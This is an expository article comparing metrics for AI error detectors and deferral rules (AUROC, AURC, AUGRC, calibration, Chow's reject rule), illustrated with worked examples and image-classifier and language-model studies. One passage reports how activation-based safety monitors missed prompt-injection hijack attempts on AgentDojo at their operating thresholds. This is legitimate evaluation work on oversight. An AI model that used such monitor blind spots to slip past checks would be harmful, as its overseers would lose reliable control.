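# Choosing metrics for error detectors that decide when an AI system should abstain, escalate or stop

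## Error detectors, deferral decisions and the metrics that connect them

An error detector scores how likely each output of an AI system is to be wrong. The output can be an image classifier's diagnosis, a language model's answer, a function call or the whole run of a software agent. The score can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, from a second model that judges the output, from disagreement among repeated samples, or from a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Throughout, a higher score means "more likely wrong". Many papers use confidence scores, where a higher score means "more likely correct", and their results still apply once the scale is reversed.

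A detector's score has no effect until someone ties an action to it, usually by setting a threshold above which outputs do not go ahead. A chatbot may then decline to answer, a screening tool may pass the scan to a radiologist, and a monitor may halt a coding agent halfway through its task. Deferral here means any of these actions. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes a five-step pipeline for language models: a model solves the problem, a detector scores the answer, a rule selects the answers that deserve more attention, a reviewer or a second round of computation intervenes on those, and the rest are released unchanged.

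The idea is much older than language models. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, trace it to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition, which assigned one penalty to misreading a character and another to refusing to read it. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and the general relation between how often a system errs and how often it rejects. This work grew into the field of machine learning with a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, split such a system into a predictor, which produces the output, and a rejector, which decides whether to let it through. They also separate rejection for ambiguity, where the model may be unable to distinguish between the possible answers in that region of the input space, from rejection for novelty, where the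 input may be unlike anything in the training data.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by how well they rank. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed papers on uncertainty in language models and found that about 60% used AUROC, a ranking metric defined below. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, found that 81 of 146 papers on predicting whether an output is correct reported only ranking metrics. This can be a problem because the detector with the best ranking score does not always lead to the best deferrals. Whether it does depends on the rule that turns scores into deferrals.

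### Three decision rules

Suppose a company has a fixed budget that covers reviewing one answer in twenty. It sorts the answers by error score and reviews from the top until the budget runs out. Only the order of the scores matters under this rule. Gulati and Wunder note that any strictly increasing transformation of the score selects the same answers, so the scores need not be probabilities. The relevant metric is error recall, the share of all wrong answers that get reviewed.

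Two more quantities follow from the same count. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, so a 5% review budget means 95% coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs only. Once the budget and the base error rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong before any deferral) are known, error recall determines selective risk:

selective risk = base error rate × (1 − error recall) / (1 − review budget)

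A paper that reports an improvement in both has therefore reported one improvement twice.

Other operators can defer as often as they like but incur a fixed penalty each time. The penalty may be a reviewer's wage or the bill for a stronger model, or it may be set by a scoring scheme, as in tests that deduct points for a wrong answer and give zero for no answer. The deferral rule then determines how many deferrals occur, and the operator wants the lowest total penalty from deferrals and missed errors.

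The remaining rule caps some harm, such as false alarms or accepted errors. A cap on false alarms limits the share of correct outputs that the system defers. For a coding agent, a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) formulates this rule as choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep the false-alarm rate within the cap. An operator can instead cap selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, and accept as many outputs as that cap allows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal disease screening, reports one metric for a fixed review capacity and another for a cap on selective risk. Risk at 90% coverage is the error rate among the cases a clinic accepts if it can recheck one case in ten. Coverage at 5% risk is the share of cases it can automate if it tolerates at most one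 wrong result in twenty among them.

In theory, the choice of deferral rule should not affect the choice of detector. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the optimal solution has the same form whether the rule sets a fixed penalty for each deferral, a cap on selective risk or a minimum coverage. The system should accept an output when its true expected loss is below a threshold and defer when it is above. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to accept with some probability. Only the threshold differs between the rules, so a detector that ranked outputs perfectly by their true probability of error would be best under all three.

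Real detectors do not sort perfectly, and two of them can be imperfect in different places.

### Two detectors and a hundred answers

In this example, two detectors rank the same 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, from most to least likely to be wrong. Detector A always detects one kind of mistake but can't tell other mistakes from correct answers. It ranks five of the wrong answers first, and the other five fall at random among the remaining 95. Detector B ranks all ten wrong answers in its top 40, but in random order among 30 correct ones. All figures below are averages over these random orderings.

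AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors detected against the share of correct outputs falsely flagged, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

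Detector B is clearly better than detector A by AUROC. For detector A, half of the wrong answers outrank every correct answer, and the other half outrank a correct answer only half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For detector B, every wrong answer outranks the 60 of the 90 correct answers that lie below the top 40, and outranks each of the other 30 half the time, so the AUROC is 60/90 + 30/90 × 0.5 = 0.83.

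The risk-coverage curve uses the same ranking to show an operator the selective risk at every level of coverage, from the few outputs with the lowest error scores to all of them. (Rejection curves show the same trade-off in terms of what the system defers.) AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, so lower is better. Franc and colleagues compute it as the plain average of the selective risks after accepting one output, two outputs and so on up to the whole set. A variant called AUGRC counts accepted errors as a share of all outputs rather than of accepted outputs.

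With detector B, the operator can accept 60 answers without an error, after which selective risk rises to the base rate of 10% at full coverage. With detector A, selective risk is already 5.3% at low coverage, because the five errors it misses are spread evenly among the answers it would accept. AURC is about 0.023 for B (0.024 when summed over 100 points) and 0.054 for A. It therefore ranks B above A, as AUROC does, but by a wider margin.

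If the company reviews five answers, it catches five errors with A. With B, one in four of the answers near the top of the ranking is wrong, so it catches 1.25 errors on average. Selective risk after the review is 5.3% with A and 9.2% with B. A catches four times as many errors as B, even though it scored worse on both summary metrics.

Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic of either metric. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that shows what AUROC measures. Average the error recall over all review budgets, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, and the result is

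average error recall = (base error rate) / 2 + (1 − base error rate) × AUROC

For A this gives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, and for B it gives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.80. B therefore catches more errors on average if every budget is equally likely. Franc and colleagues describe AURC in a similar way, as the selective risk to expect when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Hardly any operator chooses a budget or coverage that way. A company that can check 5% of its answers gains nothing from B's advantage at a budget of 40%, yet most of B's lead in AUROC comes from budgets of that size.

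Detector A is better at budgets below 24 reviews and B is better above that, while at 24 each catches six errors. The metrics and the decisions can disagree only if the detectors swap places like this. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that when two models have the same accuracy, one dominates the other on the ROC curve exactly when it dominates on the risk-coverage curve. If A's curve had been above B's everywhere, A would have come first on every ranking-based metric and at every budget. The curves are therefore worth plotting before deciding which area to report.

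AUROC is a fair way to compare two detectors that score the same outputs, but it can favor the worse system when the detectors are attached to models with different accuracy. Ding and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that was 95.3% accurate. Out of 10,000 predictions, they turned 300 of the least confident correct ones into errors. The damaged classifier was not better than the original at any confidence threshold, but AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1% because the new errors were all among its least confident predictions and so were easy to rank. AURC, which reflects the model's accuracy as well as the ranking, got worse by more than a third.

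### The same detectors under a cap

A low cap on false alarms gives much the same result as a small budget. Suppose the operator may defer at most 5% of the correct answers, which is 4.5 of the 90. Within that limit, A catches 5.25 errors and B catches 1.5. The two detectors catch the same number of errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%. At a rate of one third, B catches all ten errors and A catches fewer than seven.

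Gaps of this sort appear in measured systems. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's activations, and one that flagged high-stakes requests reached an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold locked for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected about 64% of the cases. An operating point is the one threshold, budget or false-alarm rate at which a detector actually runs. The gap was larger on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. At its 5% operating point, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao treats the AgentDojo evidence as thin because the plan had called for at least 40 such cases, but zero detections in 38 cases is hard to attribute to chance.

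False-alarm caps raise two practical difficulties that ranking metrics don't show. The first is whether the cap applies to each check or to the whole task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. An operator who promised to interrupt at most 5% of harmless tasks would exceed that limit eightfold, even though each check meets it. The second difficulty is the amount of data needed. To certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. With fewer, it yields no usable threshold, however good the ranking.

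The choice of detector can be even more sensitive to a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. If the limit is 6%, the operator can accept 95 answers with detector A and 78 with detector B. If it is 5%, the operator can still accept 75 with B but none with A, because A's selective risk stays at 5.3% however few answers the operator accepts. The better detector therefore depends on the limit, which neither AUROC nor AURC takes into account.

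### The price rule

For an operator who pays by the review, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *c* the cost of one review and *L* the loss from a missed error. Assume a perfect reviewer, who repairs every wrong answer and leaves every correct one alone. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Reviewing it costs *c* whatever the answer turns out to be. Reviewing is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, which gives Chow's reject rule in its simplest form:

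defer when *p* > *c* / *L*

If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a review, the operator should review every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The threshold does not depend on the base error rate or on how many answers the operator has already reviewed, so the operator can decide whether to review each answer separately.

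Under this rule, a detector is judged by the total cost of its decisions. Estienne and colleagues write the average cost per output as the average cost of an accepted output times coverage, plus the cost of a deferral times the share deferred. Papers that report cost-weighted utility do the same calculation with the sign reversed, averaging the values they assign to each correct output, error and deferral.

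For each detector, the best number of reviews depends on the cost of a missed error, measured here in reviews. With A, each of the first five reviews is certain to catch an error, so these are worthwhile once a missed error costs more than one review. Each further review has only a 5-in-95 chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than 19 reviews. With B, the first 40 reviews cover all the errors. Each has a one-in-four chance of catching one, so all 40 become worthwhile once a missed error costs more than four reviews.

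| Cost of a missed error (in reviews) | Answers reviewed with A | Total cost with A | Answers reviewed with B | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

If a missed error is less bad than one review, the best policy is to review nothing, and the two detectors are equal. If it is between one and seven times as bad as a review, A gives the lower total loss, and above seven times B does. AUROC ranks B higher, which is correct only for operators above that threshold. Someone choosing between A and B therefore needs only a rough estimate, good enough to tell whether a missed error is more or less than seven times as bad as a review.

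This derivation relies heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. Real reviewers can differ widely, and their own accuracy on the task can be a poor guide to their value as reviewers. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two language models working alone each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. When each checked a third model's drafts, one ended up with 51 more correct answers than the other.

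Suppose the reviewer corrects only half of the wrong answers sent for review and still leaves the correct ones intact. Each review then prevents half as much loss on average, and the threshold in Chow's rule doubles. If a missed error counts as much as ten reviews, the total loss, measured in reviews, is 80 with detector A and 90 with detector B. With a perfect reviewer, it was 55 with A and 40 with B. Detector B now has the lower loss only if a missed error counts as much as more than fourteen reviews, up from seven. A team that assumes flawless review may therefore choose the wrong detector, and measuring the detectors alone would not reveal the mistake.

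The derivation also assumes that *c* and *L* are the same for every answer. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) rejects this assumption and proposes prioritizing answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether anyone can act on the error, how much harm it would cause and how much the check costs. On the paper's benchmark, with a 20% review budget, ordering by risk alone and ordering by review value performed almost equally on one measure but differed on another. The size of the gain from using review value is uncertain because the benchmark had to assume which types of error a reviewer can act on. The principle still seems sound, and Chow's rule accommodates it if *c* and *L* vary between answers.

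### Where calibration enters

With a fixed review budget, the detector only has to rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. The price rule compares *p*, the detector's estimate of that likelihood, with a threshold set independently of the detector, so *p* must also be calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the outputs that a detector gives a 20% chance of being wrong should be wrong. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is the best score. It is computed by grouping outputs into bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each bin's average stated probability and its actual error rate, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs.

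A well-calibrated detector can still be a poor one. Liang and colleagues point out that a constant score can have an ECE of zero without ranking anything. In the running example, a detector could give each of the hundred answers a 10% chance of being wrong, which matches the overall error rate but doesn't help choose among the answers.

Understating the chance of error, the opposite failure, does more harm. Suppose a missed error is as bad as ten reviews, so Chow's rule calls for review when the chance of error is above 10%. Detector B keeps its ranking but states a 5% chance of error for each answer in its top 40, where the true chance is 25%. It correctly states zero for the other 60. No answer is reviewed, all ten errors go out, and the total loss is equivalent to 100 reviews instead of 40. AUROC is still 0.83 and AURC is also unchanged, because the ranking is the same. Detector A with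 accurate probabilities would have a loss of 55, so the miscalibrated B is a much worse choice.

B's ECE of 0.08 would show that its probabilities were off, but not how much that mattered. Had B stated 9% for its top 40 answers, the ECE would have been 0.064 and the cost still 100. At 11%, the ECE would have been only slightly lower, at 0.056, but all 40 answers would have gone to review and the cost would have dropped to 40. At 90%, the ECE would have been 0.26, by far the worst of the four, yet the cost would still have been 40. Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this observation to develop a method that avoids estimating the probabilities altogether. If the rule requires more than 80% confidence in a label, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or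 96%.

ECE can also miss a calibration error at the threshold. Ding and colleagues examined an image classifier whose confidence, for predictions between 90% and 100%, was off by only about two percentage points on average. Within that bin, predictions with 90% to 91% confidence were right just half the time. The average hid this because most predictions in the bin had confidence near 100% and were well calibrated. An operator who accepted any prediction with a stated chance of error of 10% or less would have accepted the 90% to 91% group, and half of those predictions would have been wrong.

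Opinions differ on how much calibration should count when comparing detectors. Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw of AURC that it ignores over- and understated probabilities as long as their ranking is unchanged. Their alternative applies Chow's rule to the stated probabilities without correcting them, then averages the resulting loss over a range of deferral penalties. A detector therefore scores worse when its distorted probabilities lead to bad decisions. A parameter sets which deferral penalties get the most weight, and they recommend the setting that punishes confident mistakes hardest when an accepted error would have severe consequences. The metric suits a developer who supplies probabilities to users whose deferral penalties are unknown. An operator who knows the penalty can compute the loss at that value instead of averaging.

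Miscalibration is often easy to repair, which is a reason to worry less about it. With B, an operator who had some labelled answers would soon notice that a quarter of those marked 5% were wrong, and could lower the threshold or relabel the scores. *Chinese Decision* (2026), for example, presents a family of language models that make probabilistic decisions in a single pass. The largest of the three models had a higher ECE than the smaller two but ranked its decisions best, with an AURC of 2.5% against 3.1% and 3.4%. When it abstained on the fifth of decisions it was least confident about, it was right on 94.7% of the rest, a higher share than either smaller model achieved. The paper calls it the best of the three for threshold-based deferral, and advises users to set the threshold on labelled data from their own application. Changing the threshold or relabelling the scores cannot fix a bad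 ranking, because the answers stay in the same order.

A single threshold may not be enough if the distortion varies across the data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which used remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. More recent work on image segmentation suggests that such effects can be large. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), an adaptive deferral rule removed about 80% of the pixel errors while deferring a quarter of the pixels. A naive global rule removed about a third as many errors, although both rules used the same uncertainty scores, which had an AUROC of 0.881.

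B's inaccurate probabilities do no harm under a fixed review budget. If the operator can review 40 answers, the 40 that B marked at 5% still have the highest scores, so the reviews find all ten errors and the cost is 40, the same as with accurate probabilities. A cap on false alarms or accepted errors is an intermediate case. It doesn't require probabilities, because the operator can set the threshold by counting either one on labelled examples, but those examples have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use. In Gao's AgentDojo test, two monitors with thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

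## Image classifiers that reject uncertain images

Developers of new error detectors for image classifiers usually don't know the review budget, false-alarm cap or deferral penalty their users will have. Papers in this area therefore tend to report one number averaged over all thresholds, most often AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC averages the wrong quantity. They proposed AUGRC instead and tested whether the switch changes which detectors rank highest.

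### Thirteen detectors on six datasets

The study compared 13 scores on six datasets, which included house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), wildlife camera images (iWildCam) and tissue slides (CAMELYON-17). The simplest score was the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen class. Several others used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times with random parts switched off. Some needed special training, such as DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier to produce a score for abstaining along with its answer. The classifiers are old (the CIFAR experiments used VGG-13, a design from 2014), so the study's rankings of the methods are mostly of historical interest, but the arithmetic of the metrics still applies.

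Traub and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the particular test images used. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each dataset, each the same size as the original test set and drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. They ranked the 13 methods on every sample and averaged the ranks. On five of the six datasets, the top three methods under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC. In significance tests, each metric's ranking was stable across the samples.

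A stable difference between methods can still be too small for most operators to notice. On SVHN, the ten best methods had AUGRC values between 3.38 and 3.55 accepted errors per 1,000 images, averaged over all levels of coverage.

The changes are also smaller when methods are ranked on the full test sets instead of by bootstrap averages. The same three methods then lead under both metrics on iWildCam, CAMELYON-17 and CIFAR-100, while the top three still differ on three other datasets. On one of these, a dataset of everyday objects called BREEDS, they differed mainly because tuning with different metrics produced different trained models. The study used each metric to choose some of the training settings for its own ranking, including whether to train with dropout. One DeepGamblers variant came seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When AUGRC was used to choose the settings for both rankings,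 the same variant tied for first by AURC, and the top three on BREEDS were the same under both metrics.

Changing the test images could shift a method's rank much more than changing the metric. Ranked by AUGRC, DeepGamblers' own score tied for first on the standard CAMELYON-17 test set but came 11th on a version with shifted data. None of the 12 more elaborate scores beat the plain class probability in every experiment.

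### How a few errors can dominate AURC

AURC is an average of selective risks, and selective risk divides by the number of accepted outputs. If the operator accepts only the image with the lowest error score and it turns out to be wrong, selective risk is 100%. The error stays in the count as coverage grows, at one half after two images, one third after three, and so on. In a test set of *N* images, an error in the *k*-th place to be accepted therefore adds

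(1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) / *N*

to AURC. AUGRC uses what Traub and colleagues call generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all *N* images whatever the coverage. The same error then adds 1/*N* at each level from *k* onwards, or (*N* − *k* + 1) / *N*² in total.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the AURC weights for a very large test set. An error first accepted at coverage *u* has weight ln(1/*u*), which grows without limit as *u* approaches zero. In AUGRC, its weight is 1 − *u*, which never exceeds one. The table compares the two weights, each scaled so that an error first accepted at 50% coverage has a weight of 1.

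| Coverage at which the error enters | Relative weight in AURC | Relative weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.2 |

These weights explain why detector B's lead over detector A was so much larger on AURC than on AUROC. Some of the errors that A misses enter the accepted set at very low coverage, while all of those that B misses enter after coverage passes 60%.

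Traub and colleagues illustrate the effect with 20 predictions, two of them wrong. One detector ranks one error as the safest prediction and the other as the riskiest. A second detector ranks both errors in the middle. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and an AUGRC of 0.050, but their AURC values are 0.205 and 0.069 respectively. A third detector has a better AURC than the first, at 0.169, even though its classifier makes twice as many errors and its AUROC is lower.

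### Two methods on CIFAR-10

Traub and colleagues found something similar on real images from CIFAR-10 when they compared the DeepGamblers score with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. This entropy measures how widely the averaged probabilities spread across the classes.

| | DeepGamblers score | Monte Carlo dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| AUROC | 0.9340 | 0.9338 |
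| AURC (thousandths) | 5.53 | 5.35 |
| AUGRC (thousandths) | 4.34 | 4.82 |

DeepGamblers had higher accuracy than dropout and very slightly better ranking, yet its AURC was worse. Traub and colleagues traced this to a few errors with very low error scores. Of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, four produced the peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to about 27% coverage. In one of these, the classifier was almost certain that an image labelled as a truck showed a car.

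A rough calculation shows how easily so few errors can decide the order of the two methods. An accuracy of 95.0% with 446 errors implies about 9,000 test images. By the formula above, an error among the tenth of images rated safest adds at least 0.26 thousandths to AURC, and an error on the image rated safest of all adds 1.1. The two methods differ in AURC by only 0.18 thousandths. They differ in AUGRC by 0.48 thousandths, and one error can add at most 0.11 to that metric.

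Many of these errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. If a picture of a car is labelled as a truck, a classifier that confidently recognizes the car will appear to have made a serious mistake. AURC may therefore magnify mistakes in the test labels, which is a good reason to distrust its results on CIFAR-10. However, the evidence that DeepGamblers ranked errors better is very weak, because the two AUROC values differ by only 0.0002. Its advantage in AUGRC comes almost entirely from making fewer errors.

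If the confident errors are real, the heavy weights on them are easier to defend. A clinic that automates only the safest-looking tenth of its scans accepts only the errors in that tenth, so those errors matter a great deal to it, while errors in the middle of the order don't affect it.

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right metric for a patient whose scan has already passed the threshold, because it gives the chance that the accepted result is wrong. But they object to averaging selective risk over thresholds. They argue that before anyone knows which scans will pass, the relevant metric is generalized risk, the chance that a scan will be both misclassified and accepted.

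### What AUGRC adds to AUROC

When every error counts equally, AUGRC depends on only two numbers, the classifier's accuracy (acc) and the detector's AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

This follows because AUGRC is the probability that a random output is wrong but still accepted when the threshold is the error score of a second random output. The first output is wrong and the second correct with probability acc × (1 − acc), and the wrong one is accepted if it has the lower error score, which happens with probability 1 − AUROC. Multiplying these gives the first term. Both outputs are wrong with probability (1 − acc)². Each is equally likely to have the lower score, so the first is accepted half the time, which gives the second term.

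For detectors A and B, which both score a system with 90% accuracy:

A: 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² / 2 = 0.0275

B: 0.167 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² / 2 = 0.020

An operator who chose the coverage at random would let through an average of 2.75 errors per hundred answers with A and 2 with B. Gulati and Wunder's identity for average error recall gives the same figures.

When a team compares detectors for a model it already has, the detectors score the same predictions and so share the same accuracy. Only AUROC can then vary in the formula, and AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so the two metrics always rank the detectors in the same order. AUGRC therefore ranks B above A, as AUROC does, even though a company that can do only five reviews would catch four times as many errors with A.

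AURC can diverge more from AUROC, as the example with 20 predictions showed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) similarly notes that a method can improve AUROC without improving the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which equals 1 − AURC.

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that averages over thresholds. One is that it should measure ranking quality as AUROC does, by how far the ranking is from a perfect one. Another is that it should improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays fixed. Together, these two requirements force a metric to agree with AUROC whenever the predictions are the same. AURC fails them because it gives more weight than AUROC does to errors among the most confident predictions. Whether that extra weight is appropriate depends on where operators set their thresholds. The requirements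 don't settle that, so failing them is a weaker argument against AURC than it may seem.

Another requirement is that a metric can handle graded losses, such as the share of a tumor that a segmentation model outlines wrongly. AUGRC can do this, but the formula above no longer holds when errors differ in severity. Suppose that the five errors A always detects are ten times as harmful as the other five, and that B can't tell the two kinds apart. Weighted by harm, AUGRC is about 0.039 for A and 0.11 for B, so A is now well ahead. B still has the higher AUROC, because AUROC only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

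In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider this flexibility only a partial answer, because Traub and colleagues motivated and tested AUGRC on selective classification and left out the varied consequences of errors in other settings. Their benchmark gives each of 15,000 questions for language models its own penalty for error, estimated by having other language models compare questions in groups of four. Three models that correctly answered between 60.5% and 61.0% of the answerable questions scored 0.748, 0.757 and 0.820 on the resulting metric, UtilityAUC. However, the main comparison is little evidence about error detectors, because most of the models did not expose usable confidence scores and Lei and colleagues therefore scored each response only by whether the model had answered or refused.

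### When the detector changes the classifier

AUGRC is more useful than AUROC when choosing a detector also means choosing a classifier, as is common in image classification. DeepGamblers changes how the network learns, and Monte Carlo dropout averages many passes, which may give a different answer from a single pass. Each method therefore has its own set of errors to detect. AUROC measures how well a detector separates its classifier's errors from its correct answers, but not how many errors the classifier makes.

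Suppose a third system has an accuracy of 95% and a detector with an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUROC is worse than B's 0.83, but its AUGRC is better, at 0.013 against B's 0.020, because it makes half as many errors. AUROC can also make a worse system look better, as it did for the classifier that Ding and colleagues deliberately damaged. That damage can't improve AUGRC, because the damaged classifier had at least as many accepted errors as the original at every threshold.

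AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking in one number, and its formula sets the trade-off between them. At detector B's accuracy and AUROC, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by 2.6 points. An operator might value ranking more than this if they can review many images, or less if they can review very few.

An older metric, excess AURC, was instead meant to remove accuracy from the comparison. Geifman and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect detector would have reached with the same classifier, so the remainder should reflect only the quality of the ranking. Ding and colleagues rejected the metric because they wanted accuracy to count, while Traub and colleagues objected that accuracy still affects the result.

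Excess AURC, which subtracts the best possible AURC for the classifier's accuracy, still depends on that accuracy. In a large test set, a detector that scores at random has an excess AURC of about 0.095 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and 0.049 if it is wrong 5% of the time, although its ranking is equally useless in both cases. Subtracting the best possible value from AUGRC also leaves a number that varies with accuracy, but dividing the difference by acc × (1 − acc) gives exactly 1 − AUROC. AUROC is therefore enough for comparing ranking alone. Normalized AURC, a rescaled form of excess AURC, still gives heavy weight to errors on the images accepted first.

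### Whether to average over thresholds

Traub and colleagues defend averaging across coverages for developing methods. Papers often report selective risk at a single coverage, such as 70%, but a detector may do well there and badly elsewhere. They compare this with ordinary classification, where sensitivity at one chosen specificity can misrepresent a classifier's general ability. An average also makes it harder for researchers to pick the one coverage at which their method outperforms the others. This argument seems sound for a public benchmark whose users will run detectors at many thresholds.

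For deployment in a specific application, "Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" recommends evaluating at the chosen threshold instead of using the full area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). If some range of coverage is known to be irrelevant, it suggests a partial AUGRC that leaves that range out.

An average over all thresholds also makes an assumption about how the classifier will be used. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as treating every coverage as equally likely. AUGRC does too, but it averages coverage times selective risk, according to the documentation for TorchUncertainty's *SCODAUGRC*, which implements the metric. AUGRC therefore gives more weight than AURC to selective risk at high coverage. Coverage levels above 90% get 19% of the total weight in AUGRC and 10% in AURC, while levels below 50% get 25% in AUGRC and 50%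 in AURC. The AUGRC weights are a closer match for a hospital that plans to automate nearly all its scans, but neither set of weights came from observing what operators do.

AUGRC averages over all coverages, as if the operator picked one at random. If a missed error counts as much as ten reviews, the total loss per hundred answers, measured in reviews, then averages 77.5 with A and 70 with B. At the best threshold for each detector, it is 55 with A and 40 with B. Much of the AUGRC average comes from thresholds that an operator who knew this weighting would avoid.

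*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures how often a classifier misses cases in safety-critical classes and plots this risk against coverage. It presents a low area under the curve as a sign that a deferral policy is safe at any coverage. But it also reports, from an experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, that a policy can have a low area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage and still be the worse choice at 80%. If so, a low area can't guarantee safety at every coverage, and a clinic working at 80% needs the risk measured at 80%.

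### AURC since 2024

AURC remains in use despite these objections. Zhou and colleagues mention them but develop AURC further, both as a quantity to estimate and as a training objective. They weight each image's error, and the weights average one, so AURC can be read as the ordinary error rate with more weight on the errors that the operator would accept first. They also show that the largest weights are the hardest to estimate from a limited test set. With 1,000 images, their approximation implies a typical error of about 0.03 in the weight of a median image and about 0.3 for one at the 99th percentile of rated safety. The AURC estimate still converges to the true value as the test set grows.

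When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers to minimize AURC directly, ResNet18, a small network, reached an AURC of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.97% after fine-tuning with the standard loss. On CIFAR-100, AURC was only slightly lower, at 6.53% compared with 6.65%. This training gives confident errors the most weight, so mislabelled training images could have an outsized influence, much as mislabelled test images did in the DeepGamblers comparison. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) connects the same weights to the inverse focal loss, a training loss that emphasizes examples on which the model is already confident.

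*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the weighted form of AURC to language models. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to classifiers with two scores, one for likely mistakes and one for images unlike the training data. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and the extended metric uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level. The paper calls the result an optimistic bound. An operator would have to find those pairs in advance, without the test labels.

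*ShiftGuard*, an image classification study from November 2026, reports AUROC, AURC and the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. A reader who plans to accept 90% of the images can look up the selective risk at that coverage directly.

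## Rechecking a fixed share of a language model's maths answers

A company that can recheck one answer in twenty already knows its operating point, so it doesn't need a metric like AUROC that averages over thresholds. Gulati and Wunder measured how well two detectors find errors at that point when language models solve maths problems. In one of their six tests, the detector with the lower AUROC found clearly more of the errors. When they replaced review with a fresh attempt by the same model, the detector that had been much better at finding errors on one model no longer led to better results there.

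### The judge and the probe

The three models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which anyone can download and inspect. Each solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates, from 6.1% to 49.4%, are a poor guide to those of current systems. After solving a problem, each model was shown its own solution and asked whether it was correct, YES or NO.

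The first detector, the judge, is the probability the model gives to YES as its next word, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. A low value means the answer is probably wrong. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, this probability has an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the word alone. Nearly all the probabilities lie within 0.02 of zero or one, but they still differ enough to rank the answers usefully. Using the bare YES or NO as the baseline would have made any rival detector look much better by comparison.

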